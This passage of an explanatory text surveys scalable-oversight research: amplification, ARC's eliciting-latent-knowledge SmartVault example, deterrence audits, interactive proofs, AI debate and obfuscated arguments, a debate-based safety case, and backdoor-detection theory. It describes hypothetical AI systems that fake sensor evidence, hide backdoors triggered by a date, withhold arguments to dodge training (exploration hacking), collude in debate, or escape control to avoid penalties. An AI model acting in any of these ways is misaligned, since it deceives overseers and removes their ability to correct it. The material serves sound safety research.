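He worries most about methods that work for no reason anyone can state. He imagines a forecasting program that fills in a large table of numbers according to some mathematical constraints and then reads its forecast from one cell. The other cells also hold accurate information about the world, but they have no labels. An evaluator can easily learn from the program's record that its forecasts are good, but to get all the information in the table, it must work out what each row refers to. An argument that explains why the method works might be much longer than the method, and some good methods may have no such argument.

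The engineers who have the finished simulation but can't tell which of its thousands of results is the harm are in this situation. Christiano is more hopeful about generators that design new reasoning methods, because an evaluator that understands the designer also learns why the designer trusted the new method. He also says that understanding which facts a program knows can be much easier than understanding the program completely. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't.

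### A team made of copies

Christiano's main idea for building a universal evaluator is *amplification*, in which a person judges a model's work with the help of many copies of that model. To judge the coating, the person might ask one copy which substances form as the coating ages, another how these react with acidic water, and a third what dose harms people. Each copy may pass parts of its question to further copies. The person combines the answers into a verdict, and the developers train the next model on such verdicts. Copies of the new model then help the person answer harder questions than the previous copies could.

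Amplification is meant to supply the ratio *k* by using a group of systems as the evaluator at every round, each about as capable as the model they judge. The group should therefore keep its advantage however capable the model becomes. This is also affordable in principle, because a group that costs ten times as much to run as the model costs less in total than the model if the developers consult it on fewer than one output in ten.

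If the process could continue for ever, the result would be a person who can consult unlimited copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. Christiano calls this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Whether HCH is universal depends on whether a large enough organisation of people can carry out any kind of reasoning that works. He does not think HCH would be universal if its members could receive any input, since a strange enough message might make a person behave badly. He would limit each member to a small range of inputs, but warns that the team as a whole might still go wrong in unusual cases.

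The argument is weakest where it requires the team to know everything the generator knows. A model learns regularities from its training data through billions of small adjustments to its weights, and some of those regularities influence its designs. The team has the same data and copies of the same model, but it reasons through explicit questions and answers. The generator may choose a formula because of a faint pattern in its chemistry data, and a copy asked "Is this formula safe?" may not use that pattern. Adding copies gives the team more computing power but may not reveal the pattern.

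### One network with two jobs

In his 2022 exchange with Alfour, Christiano described a way to close this gap. One large network has two output parts, or heads, called the planner and the supervisor. The planner proposes actions, and developers reward it for plans that look good to people with AI help. The supervisor answers questions, and developers reward it for answers that such people judge accurate. Training adjusts the shared network to serve both heads, so whatever the planner learns to represent is at least available to the supervisor.

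Alfour asked what would happen if the planner used a tool, such as a calculator, that the supervisor lacked. Christiano answered that if consulting the calculator seems risky, the supervisor can give the plan a low reward, and if the planner goes ahead, both heads receive the result. He noted that Leike's plan differs on this point. If the supervisor is systematically wrong about which plans are risky, training should correct it.

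That last step works only for mistakes that are discovered. If a leaching coating never leads to a bad result during training, nothing corrects a supervisor that approves it, and nothing makes the supervisor use the planner's information about the coating. Christiano's own research concentrated on this second problem.

Alfour's other objection was that the network is the wrong thing to watch. A planner with internet access can keep notes there, build tools and work with other systems, so the dangerous thinking may take place across the whole arrangement. Christiano replied that the supervisor judges each plan by its effects, including the effect of building something unsafe, so Alfour would have to explain why that judgment would fail. But he agreed that even a system with only pencil and paper can think in ways that the network alone cannot. Such a system could deliberately cause a catastrophe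 even though no part of the network represents that it is doing so.

This affects what counts as a recognised harm. If the system uses a notebook to work out the leaching formula, the harm may not appear in the network's activations at any single moment. An evaluator would also have to read the notebook and understand how the notes fit together.

### The diamond and the camera

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group founded by Christiano, singled out the part of the problem that a shared network leaves open. ARC called the task *eliciting latent knowledge* and explained it with SmartVault, an imaginary vault that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The system controls doors, locks and robotic arms, and a camera films the diamond. Before acting, the system predicts what the camera would show under each plan, and the owners choose the plan whose predicted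 film looks best.

Now suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens. The predicted film looks perfect, but to predict it correctly the system has to account for the thief's photograph, so its internal model very probably represents that the diamond is gone. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, explains the idea with a bank robber who tampers with a camera.

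The owners want to ask the system directly whether the diamond is in the vault. ARC imagines them training a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the internal activations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases where they know the answer, hoping it will learn to translate what the system knows. But training might equally produce a reporter that predicts what a person watching the film would believe and gives that as its answer.

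| What happens | Reporter that says what the system knows | Reporter that says what a person would believe | Owners' answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Thief takes the diamond on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Thief takes the diamond and fakes the film | Gone | Safe | None, or "safe" by mistake |

The honest reporter and the one that imitates people disagree only when the film fools people, and in those cases the owners don't have the right answer to train on. Even a few wrong labels make training favour the imitator. If a fake film deceives the owners in 20 of the 10,000 cases they label, the imitator scores 100% and the honest reporter 99.8%.

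Better labels don't remove the problem. If the owners hired experts, added sensors or used AI assistants, fewer fakes would deceive them, but a reporter that has learned to predict people's beliefs can learn to predict the beliefs of better-informed people too. The owners could also add a preference for simple reporters, on the theory that telling the truth is simpler than modelling a person. ARC objected that the system may think about the world so differently from people that translating its thinking into human terms would take a longer program than imitating a person. ARC wanted a method that works even in that worst case and did not find one.

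Shared data, shared weights and more computing power are therefore not enough in theory. The evaluator also needs a reason to believe that an answer comes from the system's knowledge, and the answers people can check don't provide one. Researchers have since used real models to test methods for drawing out latent knowledge, and conditions there may be easier than in ARC's worst case.

### ARC's programme in 2026

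ARC has since moved from reading a model's knowledge to explaining why the model behaves as it does. In June 2026, ARC researcher Mike Winer gave his own account of the current plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would record each new piece of structure that forms in a network during training. They would use that record and the weights to estimate how often the model will do something catastrophic, then train it to lower the estimate, without having to wait for a catastrophe to turn up in tests.

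The work centres on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that, for any type of network and any level of precision, some method that reasons from a network's structure predicts the average behaviour of typical networks of that type at least as well as running them on random inputs does. Such a method must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Winer illustrates this rule by asking for the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (roughly a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

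Suppose someone scores 1,000 of these numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd. The ordinary estimate is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the other billion are like the sample. The structural method starts from a reason to expect evens and odds to balance, and treats the sample only as 1,000 known entries among a billion. This gives 40 ÷ 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The second estimate could also be wrong if the reason behind it is wrong, but the choice of sample can't cause a large error about the numbers nobody has examined.

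A generator can behave well on every sample an evaluator tests and badly on other inputs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No test in 2026 would include this trigger by chance, but the network must contain the rule that detects it.

So far the results concern small or random networks. Hilton's team worked with language models of one to four layers. Winer reports a method that beats sampling on simple networks with random weights, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve such methods. Training gives networks the structure that makes them useful and possibly dangerous, and Winer says that ARC does not fully understand how to find and use such structure in even one non-trivial case. He thinks that researchers must watch the structure form during training, because a sufficiently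 scrambled program might be impossible to analyse in practice.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the closest successor to SmartVault. The camera usually shows a diamond because there is one, and the method aims to flag cases where it shows a diamond for some other reason. Winer writes that nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold.

Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026, and *Returning to ARC* describes two bets behind its programme. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the riskier bet, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He had the same hope in 2019 about translating atoms into people, and now applies it to whole networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems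 make its own researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

Christiano calls the programme a backup plan because he thinks there is a 20 to 30% chance that current methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He has in mind a breakdown in which people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. He also thinks that no single current approach gives people a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

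*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes another way to inform the evaluator, which is to train a model on a large collection of experiments on one particular AI system. People could then ask the model whether the system has a goal it would not admit to. The research organisation Transluce, which plans to do this, would train the model on many tasks with verifiable answers, so SmartVault's difficulty returns for questions whose answers nobody can verify. Experiments do have one advantage over the owners' labels, because researchers know the truth about situations they set up themselves.

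### Making rare detection enough

If the evaluator can't know everything that the generator knows, it can fall back on deterrence, as in the one-in-ten audit of coatings, where a penalty above nine times the gain was enough. Saunders takes the general principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must become larger as it becomes less certain. For a check that finds a forbidden design with any probability *p* above zero, and a generator that gains *g* when the design gets through, the same sum shows that harmful designs don't pay if the penalty L satisfies

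L > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

At a detection probability of 1%, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. In the library, where the evaluator reads 1,000 of ten million books, it must be more than 9,999 times the gain. The evaluator doesn't need to know *p* exactly, because a penalty based on a lower limit for *p* is large enough for any higher value. It also doesn't need to understand the generator's reasoning, so long as some random check would expose every harm the generator recognises.

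A penalty this large also affects sound designs. If the check wrongly flags 1% of them, then at 99 times the gain the average sound design loses 0.99*g*, almost as much as a harmful one stood to gain. Saunders describes a milder version, in which the generator is unsure whether it has broken the rule. It prefers writing about an obscure blog post to writing about Shakespeare, because with Shakespeare it is more likely to repeat some critic's point by accident. The penalty also gives the generator a reason to prefer designs whose faults, if any, are hard to find, which lowers *p* for the evaluator.

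The scheme also assumes that the generator understands the rule and does the calculation. A system that learns only from its own rewards may never receive the penalty. If *p* is one in a million and the system submits 100,000 harmful designs during training, the check has about a 10% chance of catching any of them. In about nine training runs out of ten, the system would learn that harmful designs are always rewarded.

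For some harms, *p* is zero and no penalty is large enough. The flawed encryption key is close to that case. An evaluator that guessed 300-digit divisors at random would need a penalty on the order of 10³⁰⁰ times the gain. Even where detection is possible, the required penalty grows as the generator improves, because the gain rises and *p* falls. If a stronger generator gains twice as much from a harmful design and is half as likely to be caught, the penalty has to be about four times as large.

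Irreversible harms are a separate problem, because the penalty comes after the harm. Fining the generator in year ten does not take the contaminant out of water that people have already drunk. Deterrence therefore has to work every time, even on a generator that has miscalculated. It also requires that the evaluator still be able to punish. Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that a powerful system trained to avoid penalties may escape human control so that it can cheat without being penalised, and would then have a reason to stop people from noticing.

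Saunders suggests a partial answer for systems that might disable their own off switch. The evaluator stops the system at a random moment, inspects its memory and punishes any plan to disconnect the switch or hide information. The check has to come before the plan succeeds, so it works only if the system starts out safe and readable, and if the evaluator can detect any attempt to become unsafe or unreadable.

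## Proof systems that let a weak judge check an unlimited generator

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a problem much like the water company's. A verifier with modest computing power must check the claims of a prover that has unlimited power and may be lying. The verifier can't redo the prover's work, but it can check a surprisingly large class of claims by asking the prover questions.

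### Questioning a prover that may lie

Suppose the generator reports that two coatings differ chemically, but the engineers can't tell them apart. An engineer tosses a coin in private, uses the result to choose a sample of one coating or the other, and asks the generator which it is. If the coatings are really the same, the generator can only guess, and however intelligent it is, its chance of being right is 50%. With a new toss each time, the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If the generator does get 20 in a row right, the engineer has good reason to believe that the coatings differ, even without being able to see the difference.

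An exchange like this is an *interactive proof*. The verifier asks questions that the prover can't predict. A prover with a true claim can answer them, and one with a false claim almost always fails.

In a harder case, the generator writes a program that runs the company's pumps according to 40 on-off sensors, and it claims that no combination of readings will make the program burst a pipe. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, so an engineer who simulated one every second would need about 35,000 years. As with the exam timetables, the hard part is showing that there is no bad case, but the engineer can settle this by questioning the generator for 40 rounds.

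The engineer first writes the rule for a burst pipe as a polynomial, a formula that uses only addition and multiplication. Each reading counts as 0 or 1, and the polynomial equals 1 for a combination that bursts a pipe and 0 for any other. The number of dangerous combinations is the polynomial's sum over all 2⁴⁰ of them, and the generator claims that this sum is 0. The questioning then goes like this:

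1. The generator sends a polynomial in the first reading alone, which gives the total over the other 39. The engineer checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum.
2. The engineer picks a random number out of about 10¹⁸, puts it in place of the first reading, and asks the generator to justify the value its polynomial gives there.
3. They do the same for each remaining reading. After 40 rounds random numbers have replaced all the readings, and the engineer works out the original formula once, with those numbers, to see whether the result matches.

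If the true sum isn't 0, the generator has to send a false polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials whose highest power is 100 can agree at no more than 100 points, so the false polynomial will almost certainly differ from the true one at the engineer's random number. The next round then starts from another false claim. Over 40 rounds, the generator's chance of going undetected is at most 4,000 in 10¹⁸.

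Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle exactly the questions in *PSPACE* (IP = PSPACE). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. Christiano's universal evaluator had to grow with the generator, but in an interactive proof the engineer's work depends only on the size of the question, however powerful the generator is.

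However, the engineer needs a formula for harm. A burst pipe may have one, but whether a contract gives one side too much power is a matter of human judgment. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) model human judgment as a black box and point out that IP = PSPACE fails for computations that consult one. The pump example suggests why. The engineer has to know what the formula gives when the first sensor reads 738,000,000,003, which can be calculated from a polynomial but not learned by asking a person, who would have no opinion about such a reading.

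*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that the method still works in two cases. In the first, the black box behaves like a polynomial with low powers. In the second, the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a few of the human answers change. Robustness helps because a prover must falsify many answers to change the result. If that requires false answers to 5% of 10,000 questions, someone who checks 100 answers at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one false answer.

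*How to Avoid Debate* treats robustness as natural to expect, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers means little. But safety claims often do depend on every answer. The truth of "none of these 10,000 components is dangerous" can depend on a single answer, and 100 random checks would find one false answer only 1% of the time.

### When the verifier is a person

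*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* replaces the error-free verifier of textbook proof systems with a person who makes mistakes. The person questions an unlimited model, which may adapt its answers to the questions. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, and the person accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks that a false one would rarely pass them all.

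Its main example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks one at random against the original records. If there are 200 requirements and one fails, each check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. Getting the chance of a false pass below 5% takes 598 random checks, so the organiser would do better to check all 200 requirements.

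Random checks work much better when a single error makes many of the possible checks fail. Suppose a reviewer must check a model's product of two large matrices, or tables of numbers. The reviewer can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of 0s and 1s, which takes far less work than redoing the multiplication, and a wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Under assumed, not measured, rates of human error, five such tests let a wrong product through at most 3.3% of the time, whereas redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort lets one through up to 6.2% of the time. If the full multiplication is only half as taxing as assumed, its figure drops to 3.4%.

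More checks also make it harder for a true claim to pass. If the model and the person together get each check right 99% of the time, a true claim that must pass 100 checks passes them all only 37% of the time.

For the leaching coating, the engineers have no complete list of requirements to sample at random, so they don't know how likely a check is to find the contaminant. One check could be enough if somebody told them where to look.

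### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The generator claims that the pump program is safe, and a critic tries to show otherwise. If the critic names a combination of readings that bursts a pipe, the judge can settle the debate by simulating it once. If no such combination exists, the critic has nothing to name. The judge can therefore treat the critic's failure to name one as evidence of safety, as long as the critic would have found a bad combination and had every reason to name it.

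Many questions about designs have more layers. Suppose the company asks whether its operators could always recover from a run of faults. They could if, for every first fault, there is a response such that, for every second fault, there is another response, and so on. With 20 faults and 20 responses, each a choice between two options, there are again 2⁴⁰ possible sequences. In the debate, the critic picks the first fault, the generator picks a response, and they take turns until they have made 40 moves. The judge then simulates only the resulting sequence. If recovery is always possible, a generator that plays perfectly will win whatever the critic does, and if it isn't, a perfect critic will win.

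Every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a question of this alternating kind. Irving and colleagues use this to prove that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time (the "quick" computation that defines P) can settle any question in PSPACE. A judge who inspects answers with no opponent to challenge them can settle only questions in NP.

Debate can also check a count. Suppose the generator says that 3,000 of the 2⁴⁰ readings cause a needless shutdown, when the true number is 3,001. The critic asks for the count in each half of the list. The two counts must add up to 3,000, so at least one is false, and the critic picks a half with a false count and asks again. After 40 halvings, only one reading is in dispute, and the judge simulates it. Irving and colleagues use the same game to count prime numbers.

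The judge can decide a debate by reading only a small part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which the prover writes out the result of every elementary step of a computation and the opponent points to one step that doesn't follow. For a computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, the judge reads 40 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. The paper proves that for any question a debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size.

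An evaluator who reads 43 bits could therefore supervise a computation of a trillion steps. Irving and colleagues call such results analogies, since nobody expects real systems to play perfectly or to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### What the debate theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes a judge who always decides the last step correctly. In the pump debate that means simulating one sequence correctly, which is easy. But a generator that knows which rare combinations the engineers misjudge can write a program that fails only on those, much as coatings can be chosen to slip past the tests. The critic will show the engineers the failure, and they will still approve the program. A dishonest critic can use the same mistakes to get a sound program rejected.

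Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to believe whatever fits their prior opinions. They suggest majority votes among judges, training, and finding out in advance which questions people can't judge. They also imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the players narrow their dispute to one inference that the judge can check without knowing what its terms mean. They say it is an empirical question whether people can do this reliably.

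The judge's procedure must also define a definite answer to whether a design is harmful. If the judge has the wrong limit for the contaminant, the debate will reach the wrong verdict even if it works as designed. The players must also be able to show the judge the relevant facts. The critic can't win with laboratory data that the judge has no way to confirm.

The halving game works for a simulation whose steps are fixed, but the coating's chemistry may involve random events. A dishonest generator could choose the outcome of each event so that every step is plausible but the whole history is extremely unlikely. For example, it could claim that a fair coin landed heads 100 times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, and a judge who examined only one toss would see nothing wrong. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

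The two sides must also be about equally strong, or the stronger may tell lies that the weaker can't refute. Developers can arrange this by using one model for both roles, which also gives the critic the generator's knowledge of chemistry. But during training, both players might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose for a while to a player that starts lying again.

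Finally, the two players must compete against each other. If developers rewarded both for appearing honest, the players could agree on a consistent set of lies. Even when only one can win, a critic might withhold an argument to keep people from learning it.

### A flaw that neither side can find

The most serious objection is that real debaters are limited, while the theorem assumes unlimited ones, who can always find the weak point in a false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters evaded questions and exploited ambiguous words, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One new rule was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved at an earlier point in the debate, so that the opponent can't later change its account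 of what it meant.

Even after every change, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which some step was wrong and neither debater knew which. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and give a recipe for it. Suppose the generator wants to defend the false claim that the coating is safe for fifty years. It picks a related statement that it thinks has a 50% chance of being true, perhaps that a certain fragment never forms in cold water. It then argues that the statement is true, and that if it is true the coating is safe. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but the generator doesn't know which. It defends each in the same way, and after ten rounds it has 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

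A judge can't tell a long argument with a hidden error from a sound one by looking at individual steps. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If instead exactly one step is wrong and it could be any of them, each step is still 99.9% likely to be right, but the argument doesn't support its conclusion.

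| What is true of the 1,000 steps | Chance that a given step is right | Chance that all of them hold |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is right | 100% | 100% |
| Each has an independent 0.1% chance of error | 99.9% | 37% |
| Exactly one is wrong, in an unknown place | 99.9% | 0% |

If the judge checks 100 steps of the argument with one error, there is a 90% chance that all of them will be right.

The critic may recognise that the coating leaches but be unable to show which step of the generator's safety argument is wrong. If the judge accepts this objection without proof, a dishonest critic can raise it against every sound coating. The generator may also have recognised the leaching from a pattern in its data, while its step-by-step argument for safety uses none of that knowledge. The engineers then buy the coating because the judge has to reject the objection, even though both the generator and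 the critic recognise the harm.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only arguments short enough for the debaters to check in full, or so robust that they fail only if many steps are wrong. They noted that an expert may be justifiably 90% confident without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check, because the expert relies on concepts and instincts built up over many cases. In the discussion that followed, a reader suggested that the honest side could open a second debate about whether the argument was suspicious in this way. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but feared that an expert's reasons would often amount to a feeling that a particular approach makes a problem messy, which is hard to defend before a judge.

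### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the problem by requiring the prover to write out its whole argument in steps simple enough for a person to judge. The opponent can go through every step, so it can find any flaw and point to that step for the judge to check. They prove that for any computation of this kind, however long, the judge needs to consult human judgment only a fixed number of times, and the honest side does little more work than it would take to solve the problem. They call this *doubly efficient* debate. The two sides also no longer need to be equally strong, since an honest side with limited computing power wins even against a dishonest side with unlimited power.

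People don't always give the same answer, so a second theorem treats each human judgment as a probability. Suppose a system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear flaws. It gives a 75% probability that a person would find such a flaw in a particular study. If its opponent disputes this figure, the judge asks a number of people and checks whether about three quarters of them find one.

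This version requires that small errors in the human answers don't add up to a large error in the result. If every answer's probability shifts by one percentage point, the result's probability must shift by less than K points, for some constant K. The number of judgments needed grows with K², so for an argument of 10,000 steps the method saves effort only if K is well below 100. Even with K equal to 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

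The larger burden is writing the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a system that has learned efficient shortcuts which people can't follow. Suppose it solves a problem in a million such steps, and explaining each would take a million steps that a person can judge. The full argument would have a trillion steps, which may be too many for the system to produce. Writing out the million shortcuts and explaining only the one that the opponent disputes would take only two million steps. But the opponent then has to know which shortcut to dispute, which brings back the problem of flaws it can't find.

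One possible remedy is to let the opponent secretly plant an answer in a similar problem and give that problem to the prover. If the prover can't solve it, the judge has reason to doubt that the prover could solve the original. This works in some examples and fails in others.

### Putting odds on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the critic's task. The prover still breaks its claim into smaller claims, but its opponent, the *estimator*, only has to state how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose estimate it disputes and says whether that estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim, and at the end a person judges what is left. In each round the prover is rewarded in proportion to the error it has exposed.

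Suppose the generator splits "the coating is safe" into ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being the false one, which means that the coating isn't safe. The generator must now show that one of these estimates is badly off. It will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is wrong by only ten points. If it uses the same tactic in the next round, the error it can expose falls to about one point, so it gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

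The same rule works for code. A reviewer who can't find a bug may still suspect one, and give low odds that the code is correct until the programmer supplies enough tests. A programmer that doesn't know where the bug is either can't show that any of those odds are unreasonable.

The theorem has two parts. First, against any dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average without using much more computing power than the prover. Second, an honest prover can always win if it can answer every smaller claim and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the odds of the smaller claims cause only small changes in the odds of the conclusion. The number ρ measures this stability. If each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

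Stability depends on an argument's structure. If a pump station is safe only when all three of its safeguards work, ρ is 3, but if any two are enough, ρ is 1.5. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim that a majority find this has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is the worst case. A dishonest estimator can understate the probability of each step by a tenth of a percentage point. Each error is too small for an honest prover to gain much by exposing it, but together they are enough to defeat the argument. Splitting the chain into ten parts, and each part into ten, doesn't help. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Here that is 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, which is no better than picking steps at random.

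When an argument is unstable, the judge rejects it whether it is true or false. This protects the water company from bad coatings but also rules out some good ones, as refusing unproved hunches did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to a computer proof checker and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee is also limited by the estimator's extra computation, which rises steeply with the number of smaller claims per round, by a factor of 128 for two and about ten billion for ten. Each claim can therefore be split into only a few smaller ones. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one, because the procedure that constructs it needs to know the true answers. Training would have to find it by other means. The theorem's first version defined stability in a way that made the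 main proof fail, and Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

The theorem guarantees accuracy only on average, which is its most important limit for the claim about recognised harms. If training reaches the right equilibrium, the generator answers correctly on all but a small share of the questions it receives. If that share is one in 200 and one coating in 300 leaches, the generator could call every leaching coating safe and still satisfy the theorem.

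### What a safety case would cover

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked how useful such a theorem would be to a company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The system works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a report, and then the company resets the data centre. A second copy answers the staff's questions but can't run any code.

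The argument has four steps:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. Continued training while the system is in use keeps that share from growing.
4. In this setting, that many mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

A theorem about debate supports only the second step, and only if people's judgments on the final questions are mostly right. The first step fails if the system deliberately avoids high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A critic could do this by never making an argument that exposes a certain kind of flaw, and observers would see a fair debate with no objections. Buhl and colleagues list several possible ways to detect this, such as training the critic further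 against a fixed generator to see whether the generator's reward drops, but they don't yet know of a reliable one.

The fourth step limits the use of the argument. In the mathematical result behind the sketch, the total loss compared with a well-behaved system is roughly the worst loss from any single decision, multiplied by the number of decisions between rounds of retraining and by the square root of the total number of decisions. With 10,000 decisions and retraining after each one, that comes to about 100 times the worst single loss. The company can easily bear that if the worst one decision can do is waste an afternoon of research, but not if one decision can contaminate a town's water.

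The sketch also leaves out questions that involve value judgments and assumes a system only slightly better than people. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis, though they expect better techniques to strengthen the argument. They discuss extending the sketch to decisions where a single mistake would be serious, but their current case depends on the organisation being able to tolerate some false passes.

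## Theorems on what no evaluator can detect

Interactive proofs and debate show how much a weak evaluator can achieve by asking the right questions, but other theorems identify tasks that are impossible for any evaluator. Several of these theorems concern methods that must work for every possible design, and an evaluator judging a single design may be in a much better position. They therefore do not prove that nobody can check a stronger system's work, although people sometimes cite them as proof of this.

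### Rice's theorem

A behavioural property of a program depends only on what the program does. Whether a program ever bursts a pipe is a behavioural property, unlike whether it has fewer than 100 lines. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

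Suppose the water company had a procedure that could tell whether any given program would ever burst a pipe. A programmer could take an unrelated program, A, and write a pump program that runs A in isolation and then bursts a pipe. The pump program would burst a pipe if and only if A finishes, so the company's procedure would reveal whether A finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do that for every program. The same argument works for other behavioural properties if the burst pipe is replaced with whatever the procedure looks for.

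Admitting only programs that always finish doesn't help, as Rice also showed. Suppose the pump program reads the number of days since installation, runs A for that many steps, and bursts a pipe if A has finished by then. The program finishes every day, but whether it ever bursts a pipe still depends on whether A ever finishes. Engineers who test the first 1,000 days and see no burst learn only that A doesn't finish within 1,000 steps.

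The theorem rules out a single method that settles the question for all programs, but people can still settle it for many individual ones. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". For example, an engineer can see that a program that never sends commands to a pump or valve will not burst a pipe. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that can answer "don't know" for some programs.

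The company can go further and refuse any program that comes without a proof of safety, but it will then reject some safe ones, as in Leike's example of the unproved prime.

The company can also restrict how programs are written. It might require every pressure command to pass through one short routine that blocks anything above 10 bar. The engineers then check that routine and confirm that the program has no other way to reach the pumps. Both checks are about how the code is written, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them, and the limit holds whatever the rest of the program computes.

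Real systems also have finite memory and finite inputs, so the theorem does not apply to them. A computer that simulated a million inputs a second could try every combination of readings for the 40-sensor pump controller in 13 days. But a language model that accepts 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, far too many to test.

Rice's theorem implies that no program can perfectly detect harm in all programs. This limit also applies to a generator that runs on a computer, so the theorem doesn't refute the claim that an evaluator can detect every harm the generator recognises. If the generator recognises that its pump program will burst a pipe, it reached that conclusion by a finite computation, which an evaluator with a copy could repeat. A perfect detector of the harms that one particular generator recognises therefore remains possible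 in principle.

### Testing for a rare trigger

Suppose the generator's pump program bursts a pipe on one input in 10¹², and the engineers try a million inputs picked at random. The chance that they find a harmful one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹²)^1,000,000 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. To have a 95% chance, they would need about three trillion tests, which would take 95 years at 1,000 tests a second.

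A million clean tests still give the engineers 95% confidence that harmful inputs make up less than about three in a million of the inputs they sampled from. How reassuring that is depends on how inputs arrive once the program is in use. If harmful inputs arrive at random, at a rate of one in 10¹², then 1,000 pumps that each take a reading every second will together receive one about every 32 years. If the trigger is a date, as in Hilton's example of a model triggered in 2032, all 1,000 pumps will receive it on the same day, and the figure of one in 10¹² doesn't measure the risk.

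This calculation concerns a single design, but it applies only to an evaluator who tries inputs at random. An evaluator who reads the program might find the line that handles the trigger, and a generator that knows the trigger could point it out.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

An evaluator who has the whole program may still be unable to understand it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how much can be detected in that position. In their terms, a backdoor is a change that makes a function give a different answer on a particular input, the trigger, while it behaves almost exactly as before elsewhere. They define a game with four steps:

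1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function from an agreed class, such as all pump controllers of a certain size, and also chooses how likely each input is.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, and it may differ from the ordinary function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
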